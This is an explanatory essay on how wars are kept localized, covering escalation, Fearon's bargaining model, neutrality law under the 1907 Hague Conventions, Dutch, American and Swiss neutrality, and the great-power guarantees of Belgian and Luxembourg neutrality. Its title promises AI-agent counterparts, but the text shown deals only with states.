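# Localizing wars: neutrality, buffer states, great-power concerts and their counterparts among AI agents

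## What keeps a war between its first two sides

Localization means confining a war to its original parties and, usually, its original territory. The states fighting the war are the belligerents, and a state that could still join it is a bystander. Governments have tried several ways of keeping bystanders out. A bystander can declare itself neutral, and the great powers have sometimes promised by treaty to protect a small state's neutrality. An attacker can assure neighboring states that it has no hostile intentions toward them. Rivals have left weak independent states between them (buffer states) or agreed to keep their forces out of a strip of land (a demilitarized zone). In nineteenth-century Europe, the strongest powers regularly consulted one another before any of them acted alone, a practice historians call the Concert of Europe. In Korea and Vietnam, outside powers observed unwritten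 limits. Any such rule, zone, agreement or habit is a firebreak, named after the strip of land that foresters clear to stop a fire from spreading.

Most wars involve only two belligerents. The political scientists Vasquez and Rundlett examined 90 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 2007, and according to Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*, 55 had two belligerents and 35 had three or more. Lesser disputes spread even less often. Ruggiero (2023), in *What Makes a World War?*, studied 2,436 international disputes, from rows over fishing to the world wars, and the vast majority involved only two countries. The few that involved many countries were far more likely to cause huge numbers of deaths.

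Researchers at Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and the most since their records began in 1946. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists the eight, seven of which were between only two countries.

### Three ways a war can grow

Strategists usually call the growth of a war "escalation". *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines it as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The study distinguishes vertical escalation (new weapons or new kinds of target) from horizontal escalation (a wider area), and adds political escalation, in which a state enlarges its aims or drops restraints on its conduct.

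A war can grow by adding parties, spreading to new territory or turning to more violent means. The first two are both horizontal escalation, but it helps to separate them when studying localization because one can happen without the other. Ukraine's attacks on Russian vessels off the coast of Libya carried the fighting to a new sea without adding a belligerent. The Express Tribune's *Widening war* (2026) cites these attacks as a sign that the war's boundaries are blurring. A state that joins a war by sending troops to an existing front adds a party but no territory.

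A change in how a war is fought can bring new countries into it. In the First World War, Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy, and this brought the United States into the war much sooner than Germany had expected. But when Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the Gulf War of 1991, Israel stayed out. Escalation often widens a war in this way, though not always, and a good deal depends on how the bystander responds.

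A localized war can still be severe. The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s stayed between two states, and both suffered immense casualties.

### Why states fight at all

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that they so often fail to agree on a split. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated this with two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, because each expects half of the $100 and pays $20. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

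Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would inflict losses of a on A and b on B, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The desire for the prize therefore explains very little, since both sides could have had some of it without the destruction. An explanation of the war has to show why they failed to agree on a settlement within the range.

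One of Fearon's two main answers is private information. Each government knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not, and talking does not easily fix this because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If both are certain of winning a $100 prize, and each values war at $80 after costs, no division of the $100 will satisfy both.

War can also result from a commitment problem, in which a deal is available but one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. A state whose power is growing fast can offer generous terms today, but nothing will hold it to them once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Powell (2006) found large, rapid shifts of power behind several versions of this problem. A prize that nobody can divide could also block a deal, though Fearon thinks this is rarer than it looks, since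 states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another.

Fearon's account treats each state as a single rational actor. It leaves out leaders who gain from war while their citizens suffer the losses, though Fearon says such cases matter a great deal in practice.

### Why a bystander joins

In *Which Wars Spread?*, Shirkey extends the same reasoning to a third state, treating intervention as another failed bargain, this time between an outsider and one of the belligerents. The outsider joins when it expects staying out to be worse than fighting.

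A bystander may join a war because it fears that it is next, hopes for a share of the spoils, or has promised to defend an ally. Sometimes it has little choice, because a belligerent attacks it or forces collide by accident. In the war that followed the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, Iran attacked seven bystanders, Jordan and six Gulf states, and on March 11 the UN Security Council demanded that it stop, by 13 votes with China and Russia abstaining (AFP, 2026).

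Alliances affect whether a war spreads, but less automatically than the usual story of 1914 suggests. In the Vasquez and Rundlett data, alliances preceded 91% of the wars with three or more belligerents and 58% of those with two, or about 32 wars in each case. A war preceded by an alliance was therefore about as likely to have two belligerents as more. Of the roughly 26 wars without a prior alliance, only about 3 had more than two belligerents.

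Shirkey studies which wars attract outsiders and traces the answer to commitment problems. Wars caused by these problems tend to run long, and the belligerents tend to want more from them, up to the destruction of the enemy's regime, because only a drastic result would remove the fear that started the war. Larger aims alarm the neighbors and also give them more to gain. Shirkey tested this using shifts in the main belligerents' relative power over a five-year period before each war. Since 1945, the estimated chance that a great power bordering the war would join was about 7% after an average shift and about 11% after a markedly larger one. Before 1945, the figures were 33% and 45%.

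A power shift is only a rough proxy for a commitment problem, and the index of national power used to measure it has well-known flaws. There are also exceptions. The Iran-Iraq War arose from a commitment problem but stayed two-sided, and the Gulf War drew in outsiders without a commitment problem. Still, the finding suggests that firebreaks are hardest to maintain in wars over a changing balance of power, where the attacker has the least reason to stop early.

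They also have to last. Of the 99 interventions in Shirkey's data, only 27 came in the first 30 days.

### What a firebreak can change

A firebreak can change a bystander's incentives, its beliefs about the attacker, the physical contact between forces, or how visible violations are. An invented example illustrates all four.

Suppose Ardia invades Borland over a mining valley, and Cassia borders both. Cassia's government estimates that it would lose 40, in arbitrary units, by fighting alongside Borland, and that doing so would end the danger from Ardia. If Cassia stays out, it sees a 50% chance that Ardia will attack it next, in which case it would lose 100. Its expected loss from staying out is therefore 50, which is more than 40, so Cassia prepares to fight.

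Ardia could change Cassia's *incentives* by offering it trade worth 15 during the war, on condition that Cassia stays out. Cassia's expected loss from staying out would then fall to 35, which is less than the 40 it expects to lose by joining, so it would stay out even though it fears Ardia as much as before.

Or Ardia could change Cassia's *beliefs* by halting its army at the edge of the valley and announcing that it wants nothing else. If Cassia then puts the danger at 30%, staying out is again the better choice. But an Ardia with plans for Cassia would make the same announcement. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) formally models this inference, in which the bystander must judge whether a first attack reflects a local grievance or begins a wider campaign.

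Neither remedy helps if Ardian and Cassian patrols meet in a forest at night and start shooting. The problem here is *contact*, and the two governments can reduce it by each pulling their patrols back ten kilometers. Morgan and colleagues call this kind of escalation accidental, and their examples include bombing the wrong target and straying across a boundary.

Suppose the border in the forest is unmarked, and Ardian truck drivers cut across a corner of Cassia to save time. Ardia thinks nothing of it, but Cassia takes it for the start of an invasion. Real governments make similar mistakes. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took the choice as a major escalation. Boundary posts and observers improve the *visibility* of violations by settling what counts as a crossing and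 making a deliberate one hard to hide. However, a government may not dare to overlook a public violation, even if it would have quietly overlooked one that nobody else had seen.

Stein (2023) notes that "escalation management" covers two ideas. In the first, officials set up ways to interrupt a process that friction and accidents can push out of control. In the second, a government chooses to limit a war. Work on contact and visibility belongs mostly to the first idea, and work on incentives and beliefs to the second. Most of the historical practices combine the two, so the table gives only the main effects.

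| Practice | What it involves | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared neutrality | A state announces that it will stay out of a particular war and takes on legal rights and duties | Incentives, visibility |
| Guaranteed neutrality | Other states promise by treaty to uphold a state's permanent neutrality | Incentives |
| Assurances and neutrality pacts | An attacker limits its stated aims, or a state promises not to join a war against another | Beliefs, incentives |
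| Buffer state | A weaker independent state lies between two rivals | Contact |
| Demilitarized zone | The parties keep all or most forces out of an area | Contact, visibility |
| Concert | The strongest powers consult and settle disputes jointly | Beliefs, incentives |
| Tacit limits | Both sides observe a restriction without agreeing to it in words | Beliefs, visibility |

Borland gains nothing from the measures that keep Cassia out of the war. Each one leaves Borland to face Ardia alone, and Borland may lose the valley or much more as a result.

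### Proving that a firebreak worked

A war that stayed small while some practice was in force might have stayed small without it. In the Vasquez and Rundlett data, 61% of wars had only two belligerents, so if six of the ten wars fought under a practice had only two, that is no better than average. The comparison is rough because the data count how many states fought, so a war that began with three belligerents and never gained a fourth is counted with the wars that spread.

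The odds that a single bystander stays out are far higher. Shirkey had sufficient data on 79 wars and paired each one with every state outside it at the start. The outsider joined the war in 96 of the 6,375 pairs, or about 1.5%. Staying out is therefore weak evidence that a treaty worked. Bolivia would stay out of a war in Burma with or without one.

Governments consider who will help the victim before they attack, so the wars on record are disproportionately those in which the attacker did not expect outside help to stop it. Keeping third parties out may therefore cause some of the small wars that are later counted as its successes. Ruggiero estimated that economic ties made potential joiners less willing to fight, which reduced the expected size of wars, but that attackers who faced less opposition attacked more often. Since the Cold War, however, the ties have restrained attackers as well.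 Whether localization has succeeded when ten small wars replace three larger ones depends on how many people die in each.

Shirkey found that bystanders with a neutrality pact with a belligerent were more likely to be attacked or occupied. This is probably because states sign such pacts with neighbors they already have reason to fear, rather than because the pacts invite invasion. The same selection bias can affect any comparison between borders with and without a buffer or demilitarized zone, since states also consider danger when deciding where to create them.

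The data on past wars are unreliable. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) checked the 95 wars in the standard dataset and found that more than 30% needed correction on at least one basic point, such as who took part, who started it or whether it was a war at all. Scholars also disagree about what counts as localizing a war. The encyclopedia EHNE describes the Crimean War of 1853–56 as localized because it did not spread across the continent. Shirkey counts it among the wars that outsiders joined, and Russia had hoped for a smaller war when it invaded the Ottoman Empire.

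There are probably too few large wars for statistics alone to settle the matter. Individual cases can help more if the bystander was close enough and strong enough to fight, had a real motive for joining, and had leaders who left some evidence of why they held back.

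## Neutrality as a legal status

A state that declares neutrality promises to stay out of the fighting (abstention) and to apply any restrictions equally to both sides (impartiality). In return, the belligerents must keep off its territory (inviolability). If Cassia declares itself neutral in the war between Ardia and Borland, each belligerent gets some assurance that its enemy will not attack through Cassia, and Cassia gets a legal claim to be left alone.

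The exchange lasts only while each belligerent prefers Cassia to stay neutral. A belligerent that invades gains a road or a base, but it has to fight Cassia's army, loses Cassia's trade and gives its enemy an ally. The law further discourages invasion by making a breach of neutrality unmistakable.

Governments wrote down the main rules of neutrality at The Hague in 1907, in Convention V for land war and Convention XIII for naval war. Both apply only if every belligerent has joined, and several belligerents in 1914, including Britain, had not ratified them. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) now treats the rules as customary law in *Neutrality* (2026), which means they bind states whether or not they signed the conventions.

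### Troops at the border

Under the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), belligerents may not move troops, munitions or supplies across neutral territory, and the neutral must not let them. If neutral Cassia let Ardian convoys through, their enemy Borland would have a reason to attack the road. The duty makes no exception for weak states, so a neutral needs an army to meet it on land. At sea, a neutral only has to keep watch as far as its means allow.

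Switzerland applied the ban on passage to aircraft during the 2026 war with Iran. On March 14 its government refused two American overflight requests and approved three others, according to the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA, 2026). *Switzerland refuses US overflights linked to Mideast war* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reported that the refused flights were for reconnaissance and that flights carrying the wounded remained legal. For later requests, according to Swissinfo, officials should refuse flights that exceed the normal average if they cannot establish the purpose.

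A beaten army that fled into a neutral country could rest there and return to the fight, so its pursuers would have good reason to follow it in. Article 11 therefore requires the neutral country to intern such troops, as far from the fighting as possible, and Article 12 requires it to feed them, with repayment after the war. When Antwerp fell in October 1914, the Netherlands interned more than 30,000 Belgian soldiers and about 1,500 British naval troops who had crossed its border.

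Article 10 lets a neutral resist violations by force without committing a hostile act. Without it, a border guard who fired on a stray patrol could give the patrol's government grounds for war. In February 1916 Dutch soldiers fired on the German airship L 19, which had engine trouble and had strayed over a Dutch island. The airship came down in the North Sea and its whole crew died, but Germany and the Netherlands stayed at peace.

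### Warships in port

Ships need shelter and fuel, so the *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* limits their use of neutral ports instead of banning it. The first two limits below are defaults that a neutral can change in its own law.

| Rule | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|
| A warship may stay 24 hours, or longer if damage or bad weather keeps it there (Articles 12 and 14) | The port turns into a base, which the enemy then attacks |
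| No more than three warships of one belligerent at a time (Article 15) | A squadron becomes too strong for the port authorities to control |
| When enemy warships share a port, 24 hours must pass between their departures (Article 16) | The two fight at the harbor mouth |
| Repairs only for seaworthiness, and no new weapons or crew (Articles 17 and 18) | The neutral adds to one side's fighting strength |
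| Usually only enough fuel to reach home, and none from the same country for three months (Articles 19 and 20) | A raider keeps hunting on neutral fuel |

A harbor master can count hours and ships without judging anyone's motives. If a ship overstays, the neutral state may disable it for the rest of the war and detain the crew. Under Article 26, a belligerent that has accepted the rules may not treat this as an unfriendly act.

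In December 1939 the German warship *Admiral Graf Spee* reached Montevideo after a battle with British cruisers. The captain wanted two weeks for repairs, but Uruguay allowed 72 hours. British diplomats wanted to hold the ship there until reinforcements came, so they arranged for British merchant ships to leave port. A warship must wait 24 hours after an enemy merchant ship sails before it can leave a neutral port. The captain was convinced that a superior force was waiting outside, and he sank his own ship. Both governments had pressed Uruguay hard, but they argued over how long the ship could stay and its repairs, and Uruguay did not declare war until 1945.

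### What private firms may sell and transmit

Article 6 of Convention XIII forbids a neutral government to supply warships or munitions to a belligerent. But under both Convention XIII and Convention V, it need not stop private firms from exporting arms to belligerents, and Convention V also permits private loans. Under Article 8 of Convention V, a neutral need not restrict the belligerents' use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. If it does impose restrictions, Article 9 requires it to treat both sides alike and to ensure that private cable owners do the same. This rule is clearly relevant to neutral computing services.

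These permissions keep the neutral's duties manageable. A government answerable for every crate and telegram would be in breach every day, and each breach would give a belligerent a grievance. But the same permission can affect the two sides very unequally. Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables at the start of the First World War, so the United States let German diplomats send messages over an American diplomatic line. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used this line to propose an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers read the message.

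Trade causes more trouble than cables do. A neutral firm may sell to either side, but the law of naval war lets a belligerent blockade enemy ports and seize contraband, meaning goods useful for war and bound for the enemy. A belligerent can therefore lawfully seize a cargo that was legal to ship. A 1909 declaration would have fixed the contraband lists, but it never came into force. During the First World War, Britain expanded its lists to cover food and almost everything else, and stopped cargoes bound for neutral ports if it thought they would travel on to Germany.

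### The Netherlands stays out, 1914–18

Germany's earlier war plan sent troops through the southern Netherlands. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, dropped that part before 1914, largely because he expected a blockade and wanted neutral Dutch ports as a "windpipe" for German trade. The change forced his armies through a narrow gap in Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed. The Dutch mobilized about 200,000 men before the fighting reached their border, so an invasion would also have tied down German troops that Moltke needed in France.

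Britain did not want Germany to hold the Dutch coast, but it did want to stop Germany from importing goods through the Netherlands. A Dutch government ban on resale to Germany would have looked like siding with Britain, so in November 1914 Dutch bankers and shipowners founded a private company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust, which guaranteed to Britain that the goods it imported would stay in the country. Dutch farmers went on selling their own produce to Germany. Britain and Germany each gained enough from Dutch neutrality to tolerate what the other gained.

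By 1918 both sides were taking more from the Dutch. In March the United States and Britain seized the Dutch merchant ships in their ports. Germany then demanded transit through the southern Netherlands for troops, munitions, sand and gravel, and threatened force. The Dutch refused the troops and munitions but accepted the sand and gravel on conditions, although gravel could be used to make concrete for fortifications. Ordinary people also suffered under neutrality, and food shortages had caused deadly riots in Amsterdam in 1917.

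### The United States is drawn in, 1914–17

No army could march through the United States, and its government mostly followed the Hague rules. American firms could sell to anyone, but the Royal Navy controlled the Atlantic. Exports to the Allies roughly quadrupled between 1914 and 1916, to more than $3 billion a year, while direct exports to Germany and Austria-Hungary fell to almost nothing. By April 1917 Americans had lent more than $2 billion to the Allies and less than $30 million to Germany.

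Germany protested that this was neutrality in name only. The United States replied that changing the rules in the middle of a war would itself favor one side. Convention XIII supports this argument, since its preamble allows a neutral to change its rules during a war only to protect its own rights.

German submarines attacked the trade directly. On May 7, 1915, one sank the British liner *Lusitania*, which was carrying rifle ammunition as well as passengers, and killed 1,198 people, 128 of them American. President Woodrow Wilson demanded that such attacks stop, and in 1916 Germany restricted its submarines for most of a year to keep the United States out of the war.

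The restraint ended when the German naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before an American army could make a difference. American factories and banks were already helping Germany's enemies, so Germany had less to lose by making the United States an open enemy. It lifted the restrictions on February 1, 1917, and Congress declared war on April 6.

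The law did not require Wilson to defend Americans' right to travel on British ships. In 1916 some members of Congress wanted to warn citizens against doing so, but Wilson had the proposal defeated. In the 1930s Congress adopted this view and banned arms sales and loans to belligerents, as well as travel on their ships.

### Germany invades the Netherlands, 1940

The Dutch declared neutrality again in 1939 and mobilized about 280,000 men, more than in 1914. Germany invaded on May 10, 1940, and the Dutch commander surrendered after five days.

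Dutch territory had become more valuable to Germany. In an October 1939 directive, Hitler called for taking Dutch, Belgian and French land as a base for air and sea war against Britain. Some early German plans would have crossed only the southern Netherlands, but the air force wanted the whole country, partly to keep British aircraft out of it. Germany also had less need to import goods through a neutral Netherlands, because it could now get grain and oil from the Soviet Union. The Dutch army was badly short of modern weapons, and German paratroopers landed behind the flooded land on which its defense relied.

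Careful legal conduct could do little about this. The Dutch had avoided open military planning with Britain and France to stay impartial, and the French troops who rushed north in May 1940 arrived too late to save them. Germany still found a pretext for invading. Its agents had kidnapped two British intelligence officers at the Dutch border town of Venlo in November 1939, and it cited the two men's contacts with a Dutch officer as proof that the Netherlands had taken sides.

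Between 1914 and 1940 the Netherlands' position, usefulness and relative strength all worsened, so the Dutch cases cannot show which mattered most. The American case does show that distance and strength are not enough if the neutral's trade decides the war. Sweden avoided invasion in the Second World War while selling Germany iron ore and letting German soldiers cross its territory, which plainly breached the ban on passage. A belligerent's interest in leaving a country alone probably protects that country better than obeying the law of neutrality does.

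### Helping one side without fighting

Strict impartiality often favors the attacker. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the United States stopped arms sales to both countries. This hurt Ethiopia more because, unlike Italy, it did not make its own weapons.

Congress loosened its rules after war broke out in Europe. In September 1940 the United States gave Britain 50 old destroyers in exchange for base rights, and in March 1941 it began supplying huge quantities of arms under Lend-Lease. The destroyer deal contradicted the Hague ban on supplying warships. Attorney General Robert Jackson argued that states had outlawed aggressive war in a 1928 treaty, so a neutral no longer had to treat the aggressor and the victim alike. Lawyers call this position qualified neutrality or non-belligerency.

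The UN Charter of 1945 bans aggressive force and lets the Security Council order members to act against an offender. Members must not assist a state under such enforcement action, so they cannot be impartial in those cases. The law of neutrality does not apply to operations that the Council authorizes, as the FDFA notes. But five countries can veto Council action, and when one of them attacks or protects an attacker, other governments must decide for themselves whom to help.

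Under the old rule, bystanders did not have to agree on who started a war. If every bystander may arm the side it thinks is right, rival bystanders may arm opposite sides, and each belligerent has reason to attack the other's suppliers. The war need not spread quickly, though. American and German ships were shooting at each other in the Atlantic by the autumn of 1941, but Hitler, busy in Russia, told his navy to avoid provoking the United States. Germany declared war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. American support short of fighting left Britain much better off than strict neutrality would have, and for more than a year it did not bring the United States fully into the war.

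### Switzerland's choice after 2022

The great powers recognized Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815. Switzerland distinguishes neutrality policy from the law of neutrality, which consists mainly of a neutral state's duties under the Hague Conventions. The policy covers whatever else the government does to make its neutrality credible, and economic sanctions fall under policy.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland hesitated briefly, then adopted the European Union's sanctions under foreign pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. Russia declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow. Switzerland stayed impartial on weapons, however, which put Ukraine at a disadvantage. It would not let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft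 guns that Ukraine was using, and it turned down similar requests from Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, Swissinfo reported.

Critics of the sanctions collected 129,806 valid signatures for a constitutional amendment that would have made Swiss neutrality "perpetual and armed". The amendment would have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland faced an attack or preparations for one. It would also have forbidden sanctions on belligerents, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop evasion of other countries' sanctions.

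On September 27, 2026, 70.15% of Swiss voters rejected the amendment, according to the FDFA. Every canton voted no, and turnout was about 47% (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026). The right-wing Swiss People's Party was the only major party in favor, though part of the left also backed it.

Supporters argued that if a neutral country punishes one belligerent, that belligerent will no longer see it as a credible neutral or mediator. Christoph Blocher, the billionaire who backed the campaign, credited 200 years without war to permanent armed neutrality, in remarks quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss voters reject proposal to strictly define neutrality*. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis, arguing the government's side in the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality initiative* (2026), said neutrality had worked for over 180 years because the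 country applied it flexibly. The long peace is consistent with both explanations, and Switzerland's mountains, army and usefulness to its neighbors may explain much of it.

The government's more practical argument was about defense. Cassis said that a country that waits for a crisis before cooperating has waited too long, which is close to what happened to the Dutch in 1940. Officials also warned that European governments might stop buying Swiss arms if Switzerland seemed unreliable. The evidence on mediation is mixed. Russia rejected Swiss representation, but during the 2026 war with Iran Switzerland kept a diplomatic channel open even after closing its Tehran embassy. It had also refused American overflights, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026) records that Switzerland stopped approving arms exports to the countries fighting Iran.

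Two months later, on November 29, 54.3% of voters approved easier arms exports to 36 partner states, which will no longer need Swiss consent for every re-export (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026). Direct deliveries to countries at war, such as Ukraine, remain illegal (Keaten, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*, 2026). However, a partner state at war may buy Swiss arms if it meets conditions set out by the Swiss government, including that it not use them in that war. Such a sale could still free the buyer's other weapons for use in the war.

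## Neutrality guaranteed by the great powers

Permanent neutrality is a standing commitment to stay out of all wars and to make no alliance that could lead to one. Without a guarantee, no other state is bound to defend the country, as was the case for the Netherlands in 1940. If the great powers have guaranteed its neutrality, an attacker that takes a shortcut through the country may have to fight them too.

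### What a guarantor owes

States that merely recognize a country's neutrality agree to respect it themselves but owe the country no help if another state invades. Under an individual guarantee, which Victorian lawyers called "several", each guarantor must enforce the neutrality whether or not the others do. A collective guarantee binds the guarantors only as a group, so if one refuses to act, the others don't have to act either.

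The British Parliament argued over this difference in 1867. Napoleon III of France had tried to buy Luxembourg from its grand duke, who was also king of the Netherlands. Prussia had a garrison in Luxembourg's fortress and objected to the sale. France gave up the purchase but demanded that the garrison leave, and Prussia would agree only if the powers guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality.

The foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, disliked the idea so much that he hesitated for two or three days before accepting. In June, according to Hansard, he told the House of Commons that a refusal would have brought the French and Prussian armies face to face, and that Austria and Italy would soon have joined the war. He also assured members that the promise was a case of "limited liability", meaning that Britain might have to act with the other signatories but never alone.

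Stanley's father, the prime minister Lord Derby, defended this reading in the Lords by citing two treaties from 1856. In March, seven powers guaranteed the Ottoman Empire's independence "in common". About two weeks later, Britain, France and Austria guaranteed it "jointly and severally" in another treaty. Derby argued that nobody would have needed the second treaty if the first had already obliged each power to fight.

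Lord Houghton objected, as Hansard records, that the only countries likely to invade Luxembourg, France and Prussia, had both signed the treaty. If a violation by one signatory released all the others, the guarantee would lapse just when it was needed. Earl Russell, a former prime minister, accepted Derby's technical point but thought Britain would still have a moral duty to resist an invader, by force if necessary. He added that Prussians were already saying it was no use signing a treaty with England. The Spectator's *The "Collective Guarantee"* (1867) had complained in May that the government did not sincerely intend to enforce the promise.

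Derby's reading was probably right as law, and Houghton was right about its effect on deterrence. But the guarantee also let Prussia withdraw its garrison without appearing to back down, which ended that year's crisis. France and Prussia went to war three years later over a different quarrel. The guarantee was too weak to stop German troops from occupying Luxembourg on August 2, 1914, and Britain held that it had no duty to act there alone.

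### Belgium becomes neutral, 1830–39

Derby said Britain had promised Belgium more. The peace settlement of 1815 had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. The Belgians fared badly in the union. Their 3.5 million people had the same number of seats in the elected chamber as 2.5 million Dutch, and in August 1830 they revolted.

The Dutch king asked the great powers for troops. France had made clear that it would respond if Prussia sent any, so helping one side could have started a general war. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia instead held a conference in London, an early test of the Concert of Europe. In December they accepted that Belgium would separate.

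The harder problem was to stop any one of the great powers from taking Belgium. According to *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* (2025), the French envoy, Talleyrand, suggested that France should have Luxembourg or a piece of Belgium. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, responded by proposing permanent neutrality, and on January 20, 1831, the envoys argued about it late into the night. Palmerston was acting largely in Britain's interest, since Britain feared a rival in Antwerp, a port well placed for an attack across the North Sea. The eastern powers would not let France have any Belgian land. None of the powers could take Belgium without a fight, but each could tolerate a Belgium that none of them controlled.

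Keeping Belgium neutral took several threats. When the Belgians offered their crown to a son of the French king, Palmerston warned that acceptance would mean war. The crown went to Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a relative of the British royal family. In August 1831 the Dutch invaded and beat Leopold's poorly equipped army. A French army marched in to save him, and the Dutch withdrew. The French then stayed on, pressing for territory and the demolition of Belgium's border fortresses, and Britain was prepared to drive them out by force.

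On November 15, 1831, the five powers signed a treaty with Belgium that made it "an independent and perpetually neutral state" and guaranteed the terms. The Dutch king rejected it and kept his garrison in the Antwerp citadel. In 1832 a French army besieged the citadel while the British and French navies blockaded the Dutch coast. Austria, Prussia and Russia refused to use force, although Derby later described the guarantee to Belgium as an individual one that bound each power. The Dutch king finally gave in, and new treaties of April 19, 1839, repeated the guarantee.

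*Germany and the Neutrality of Belgium* (1914), a comment in the American Journal of International Law, reprints the main clauses. They oblige Belgium to remain neutral toward all other states and place the arrangement under the powers' guarantee. They do not specify what a guarantor must do about a violation, how soon, or with what forces.

### Britain spells out its threat, 1870

In July 1870, France and Prussia went to war next to Belgium. The Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, then leaked an old French proposal to annex Belgium, which alarmed the British government. It obtained £2 million and 20,000 more soldiers from Parliament and offered France and Prussia the same treaty.

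Prussia signed a treaty with Britain on August 9, 1870. According to the text in The London Gazette, Britain would use its army and navy alongside Prussia if French forces violated Belgian neutrality. France signed two days later, and The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French* contains the same promise to France against Prussia and its German allies. Britain would not join the general war beyond Belgium's borders. Both treaties were to last until twelve months after the peace, when the parties would return to relying on the 1839 guarantee.

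These treaties supplied most of what the older one lacked. They named the violators, the response and the place where Britain would fight. They also gave each belligerent a reason to leave Belgium alone, since doing so could keep Britain out of the war.

France and Prussia both left Belgium alone. In September the Germans surrounded a French army at Sedan, about ten kilometers from the Belgian border, and it surrendered. It is hard to say how much Britain had to do with keeping the two sides out of Belgium. Prussia was winning without Belgian roads, and by the time France most needed them, its army could hardly choose where to go.

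Even then, the British prime minister, William Gladstone, would not call the older obligation automatic. He rejected the doctrine that a guarantee binds every party regardless of its position when the time comes to act, in a passage reproduced on The Lonsdale Battalion, a website on the First World War.

### Germany invades, 1914

By 1914 Germany's war plan depended on marching through Belgium. France had fortified its border with Germany, so the Germans planned to go around the forts, beat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. On July 31 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, asked France and Germany to promise to respect Belgian neutrality. France agreed, but Germany would not.

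Germany demanded free passage on August 2, and Belgium refused the next morning. German troops crossed the border on August 4. That day the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that the invasion broke international law. He pleaded necessity and said Germany would repair the wrong once it had reached its military goal. Britain declared war that night.

The guarantee failed to deter Germany partly because Germany stood to gain so much. Britain could send only about 100,000 soldiers at first, and German generals expected to win before many more arrived. Britain's threat was also much vaguer than in 1870. Young's *Emotions and the British Government's Decision for War in 1914* recounts that, only days before the invasion, the British Cabinet decided that the 1839 guarantee was more a question of policy than of legal obligation.

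Britain also offered Germany no reward for respecting Belgian neutrality. On August 1 the German ambassador asked whether Britain would stay neutral if Germany kept out of Belgium, and Grey declined to promise it. He had good reason, since a promise would have left France to fight alone. But his refusal meant that Germany might spare Belgium and still end up at war with Britain.

### A threat that can widen the war

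A guarantee deters by threatening to bring another power into the war, so if the threat fails, the war grows. Whether guarantees localize wars on balance depends on two probabilities: the chance *v* that a belligerent violates the neutral's territory, and the chance *j* that a particular outside power joins the war if that happens. The chance that the war widens in this way is *v* × *j*. A guarantee is meant to lower *v* by raising *j*.

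Suppose that without a guarantee *v* is 40% and *j* is 25%. The war then has a 10% chance of widening through the neutral country. If a guarantee raises *j* to 90%, it lowers that chance only if it also reduces the chance of violation to below about 11%. A guarantee that halved violations to 20% would help the neutral country but raise the chance of the war widening through it to 18%.

The example omits how a guarantor's entry can widen a war. Britain brought its whole empire into the war in 1914, and Japan joined within three weeks, citing its alliance with Britain. The guarantee also failed to protect Belgium. German troops killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months and occupied most of the country for four years.

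Britain's 1870 formula was one way to soften the problem, because it confined any British fighting to Belgium. The limit probably would not have held, because a British force defending Belgium against France would have needed to stop French reinforcements, many of them still in France.

### Would Britain have fought anyway?

The historian Douglas Newton thinks Belgium was the occasion for Britain's entry into the war, not the cause. In History News Network's *Hard Truths about Britain's Entry into World War I*, he points out that the Cabinet promised France naval help on August 2, two days before the invasion, and that four ministers resigned in protest. On this view, the invasion made it much easier for politicians who had already chosen war to win support for it.

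There is good evidence for older motives. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, wrote on August 2 that it was against British interests for France to be "wiped out as a Great Power". Talking Humanities' *Belgian pledge Britain's moral trigger for entering the Great War* (2014) puts the European balance of power first and treats Belgium as an honorable way for Britain to enter the war united. Grey mixed the two motives in his August 3 speech to Parliament (in the version on The Lonsdale Battalion), arguing that the treaty served the guarantors' interests as well as Belgium's.

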